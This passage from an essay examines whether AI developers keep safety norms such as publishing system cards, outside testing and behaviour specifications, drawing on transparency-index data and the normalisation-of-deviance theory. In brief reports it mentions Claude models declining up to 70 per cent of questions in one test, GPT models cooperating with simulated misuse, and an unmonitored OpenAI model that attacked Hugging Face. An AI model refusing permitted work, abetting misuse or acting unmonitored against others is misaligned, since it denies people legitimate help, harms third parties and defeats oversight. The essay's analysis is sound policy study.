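Other people treated these lapses as violations, which is good evidence that a norm existed. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called xAI's omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025). Google said it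 had kept its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model.

The norm didn't collapse, though the lapses came close enough together to suggest a cascade. Google published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in late June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with a card that devoted about sixteen pages to biological and chemical weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

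By November 2026, cards were again routine at the largest American developers. Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares cards for more than twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. xAI has been less consistent. In June 2026 the software vendor Ask Sage listed cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 but no formal card for Grok 4.20. California law now requires large developers to publish some of the information found in these cards, so the recovery may no longer depend on the norm alone.

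Some companies now disclose more than they would in a release card. Anthropic included unreleased models in its August 2026 risk report. The next month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced voluntary reports on models that behave in unexpected or worrying ways, starting with six from the previous six months.

The norm is much weaker outside this small group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on how much information they share. Three earned B− or better, and the other six D+ or worse. Granovetter's model would produce this gap if a few companies had low thresholds and the next company needed to see many more publishing before publishing too. But the gap could equally reflect money, since the companies with the best grades may have larger safety teams.

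### Outside testing

Outside testing is harder to track because much of it happens in private. A developer might give a government institute or a specialist company access to a model before release and say little about it afterwards. In August 2025 Google confirmed that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5, but the lawmakers complained that Google had earlier refused to say so.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Stanford and other universities, found that such silence is common. Of the 13 developers it scored on disclosure, five named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not. The index measures disclosure, so it can't show how many developers used outside testers, and a count of testers wouldn't show how much access they had.

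OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped an earlier promise to keep giving outsiders access for testing, but a year later the Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. An unwritten norm of outside testing may have sustained the practice, or OpenAI may have found the testers useful.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse.

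The exchange fits Bicchieri's account well. Each company let a rival look for embarrassing flaws, and each could expect the other to accept the same risk. But the models were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay a release. And two companies doing something once gives a third little reason to think anyone expects it to join in.

### Statements of how a model should behave

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024. Both documents describe how a model should respond to people, including when it should refuse. The Model Spec ranks the instructions a model may receive, so that OpenAI's rules override those of a business customer, whose rules override a user's. Anthropic's current constitution gives more space to the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Both companies have released versions that anyone,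 including a rival, may legally copy in full and reuse.

This practice has spread further than reporting on risks. On average, the developers that Wan and colleagues scored disclosed 67 per cent of the index's items on intended behaviour and 32 per cent of its items on risks. xAI disclosed none of the risk items but three of the four behaviour items, as many as OpenAI. Satisfying the behaviour items is easier than writing a constitution, since they include publishing a model's standing instructions.

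The likely reason for the difference is that a statement of good intentions can help to sell a model, while a report on its dangers might be used in a lawsuit. A norm can spread widely if companies lose little by following it, but its spread doesn't show that they are willing to give anything up.

Rules about what customers may do with a model can be expensive to keep, and some have not lasted. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had banned military uses and then moved towards military work between 2024 and 2026. They may have relaxed their bans because rivals did, as the threshold model predicts, or because governments offered all of them contracts at about the same time.

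### What the transparency index can show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure disclosure norms among AI developers. Its researchers award one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company makes public. Two people score each item independently, and companies can challenge the results. The latest edition appeared in December 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
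|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public documents | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

Average transparency scores rose sharply and then fell almost as far, but the method changed both times. In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports, and much of the increase came from information that companies published in response. In 2025 they kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so a company could have disclosed the same things in both years and lost points.

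Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Fewer companies were also willing to take part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of them did so in 2025, and no new companies joined. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed fell from 74 to 30 per cent. One that declined said its team was too busy.

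IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy, so it may be responding to customers more than to a norm. The large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

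OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. If each company's points had been distributed at random, their scores would have matched on about 51. The two companies may watch each other closely, but some items are easier for any company to disclose, which would produce part of the overlap without imitation.

### Whether deviation becomes normal

A company may also abandon a norm without anyone deciding to. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea Diane Vaughan developed to explain the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before Challenger's final launch in January 1986, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

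Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success makes people overconfident. Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from reaching people who could act on them. And overseers grow too close to the people they oversee, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

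They argue that all four appear in AI development, where developers also write and enforce their own rules. Unlike ceremonial adoption, this process can happen even when a company follows its rules. A company can complete every test it promised and still accept a little more risk each time.

Safe releases are weak evidence, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Suppose each release carries either a 1 per cent or a 5 per cent risk of disaster, with both equally likely at first. The chance of ten safe releases in a row is about 90 per cent at the lower risk and 60 per cent at the higher. Ten safe releases therefore raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to about 60 per cent. Applying this result to an eleventh model also assumes that it is no more dangerous than the first ten.

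The history of system cards counts against the argument that deviation becomes normal when no disaster follows. Companies broke the norm of publishing the cards in 2025 and nothing terrible happened, but the largest developers then went back to publishing them. Disclosure about the security of model weights also improved. Most of the companies that made the White House commitments had disclosed nothing about it, but Wan and colleagues found that eight of the thirteen companies they assessed disclosed their measures, partly in response to the index.

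In both cases outsiders could see what was missing and complained or asked about it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, also raised concerns before the Challenger launch, but they did so in a private teleconference with NASA administrators, and managers overruled them. So the theory probably applies best to practices that only insiders can observe, such as how long staff have to run a test. Outsiders could not see that OpenAI was failing to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face, and the company tightened its practice only after the breach.

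Safety testing could also be weakening even though the publication of system cards has recovered. A company might publish a card for every model but spend less time on the tests described in it, and a count of cards wouldn't reveal this.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from AI companies is equally consistent with learning. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often organisations drift and then correct themselves. To tell learning from the normalisation of deviance, they propose looking at whether a company changes its policies in response to new information about safety or in response to competition. Anthropic cited both difficulties with testing and what its rivals might do in its February 2026 revision, so this approach won't always give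 a clear answer.

### Norms and written frameworks compared

How easily a company can copy, change or drop a norm depends largely on whether outsiders can see it.

| | Written framework | Visible norm, such as publishing a system card | Private norm, such as outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy | Easy to copy the text, harder to copy the work behind it | Easy to copy the format, and rivals' cards reveal some of their methods | Hard without experienced testers and mutual trust |
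| To adapt | Requires a new version | Requires no announcement | Requires no announcement |
| To drop unnoticed | Possible one clause at a time, though old versions allow a comparison | Difficult, since people look for the card at release | Easy, unless a tester or employee speaks up |

Unwritten norms are easier to adapt than frameworks because nobody has to approve a new text. OpenAI narrowed the norm on system cards with one sentence about GPT-4.1. This is useful when a practice no longer makes sense, but critics have no earlier text to compare with the new practice.

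Writing a norm down therefore makes small retreats easier to find, as long as somebody reads both versions. Many of the changes that companies hadn't clearly announced in their frameworks were found only through Zhu's line-by-line comparison. By contrast, Fortune reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card about two weeks after the release. A practice that everyone can see may be harder to drop unnoticed than a clause in a long document.

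Bicchieri suggests that private norms may outlast public ones, because people can't see how many others have stopped following them, but that they may collapse very quickly once people find out. If developers learned that most of their rivals had cut back on outside testing, those still paying for it might stop too. Critics who expose a violation can shame the company responsible, but if they add that everybody does it, they also give other companies a reason to do the same.
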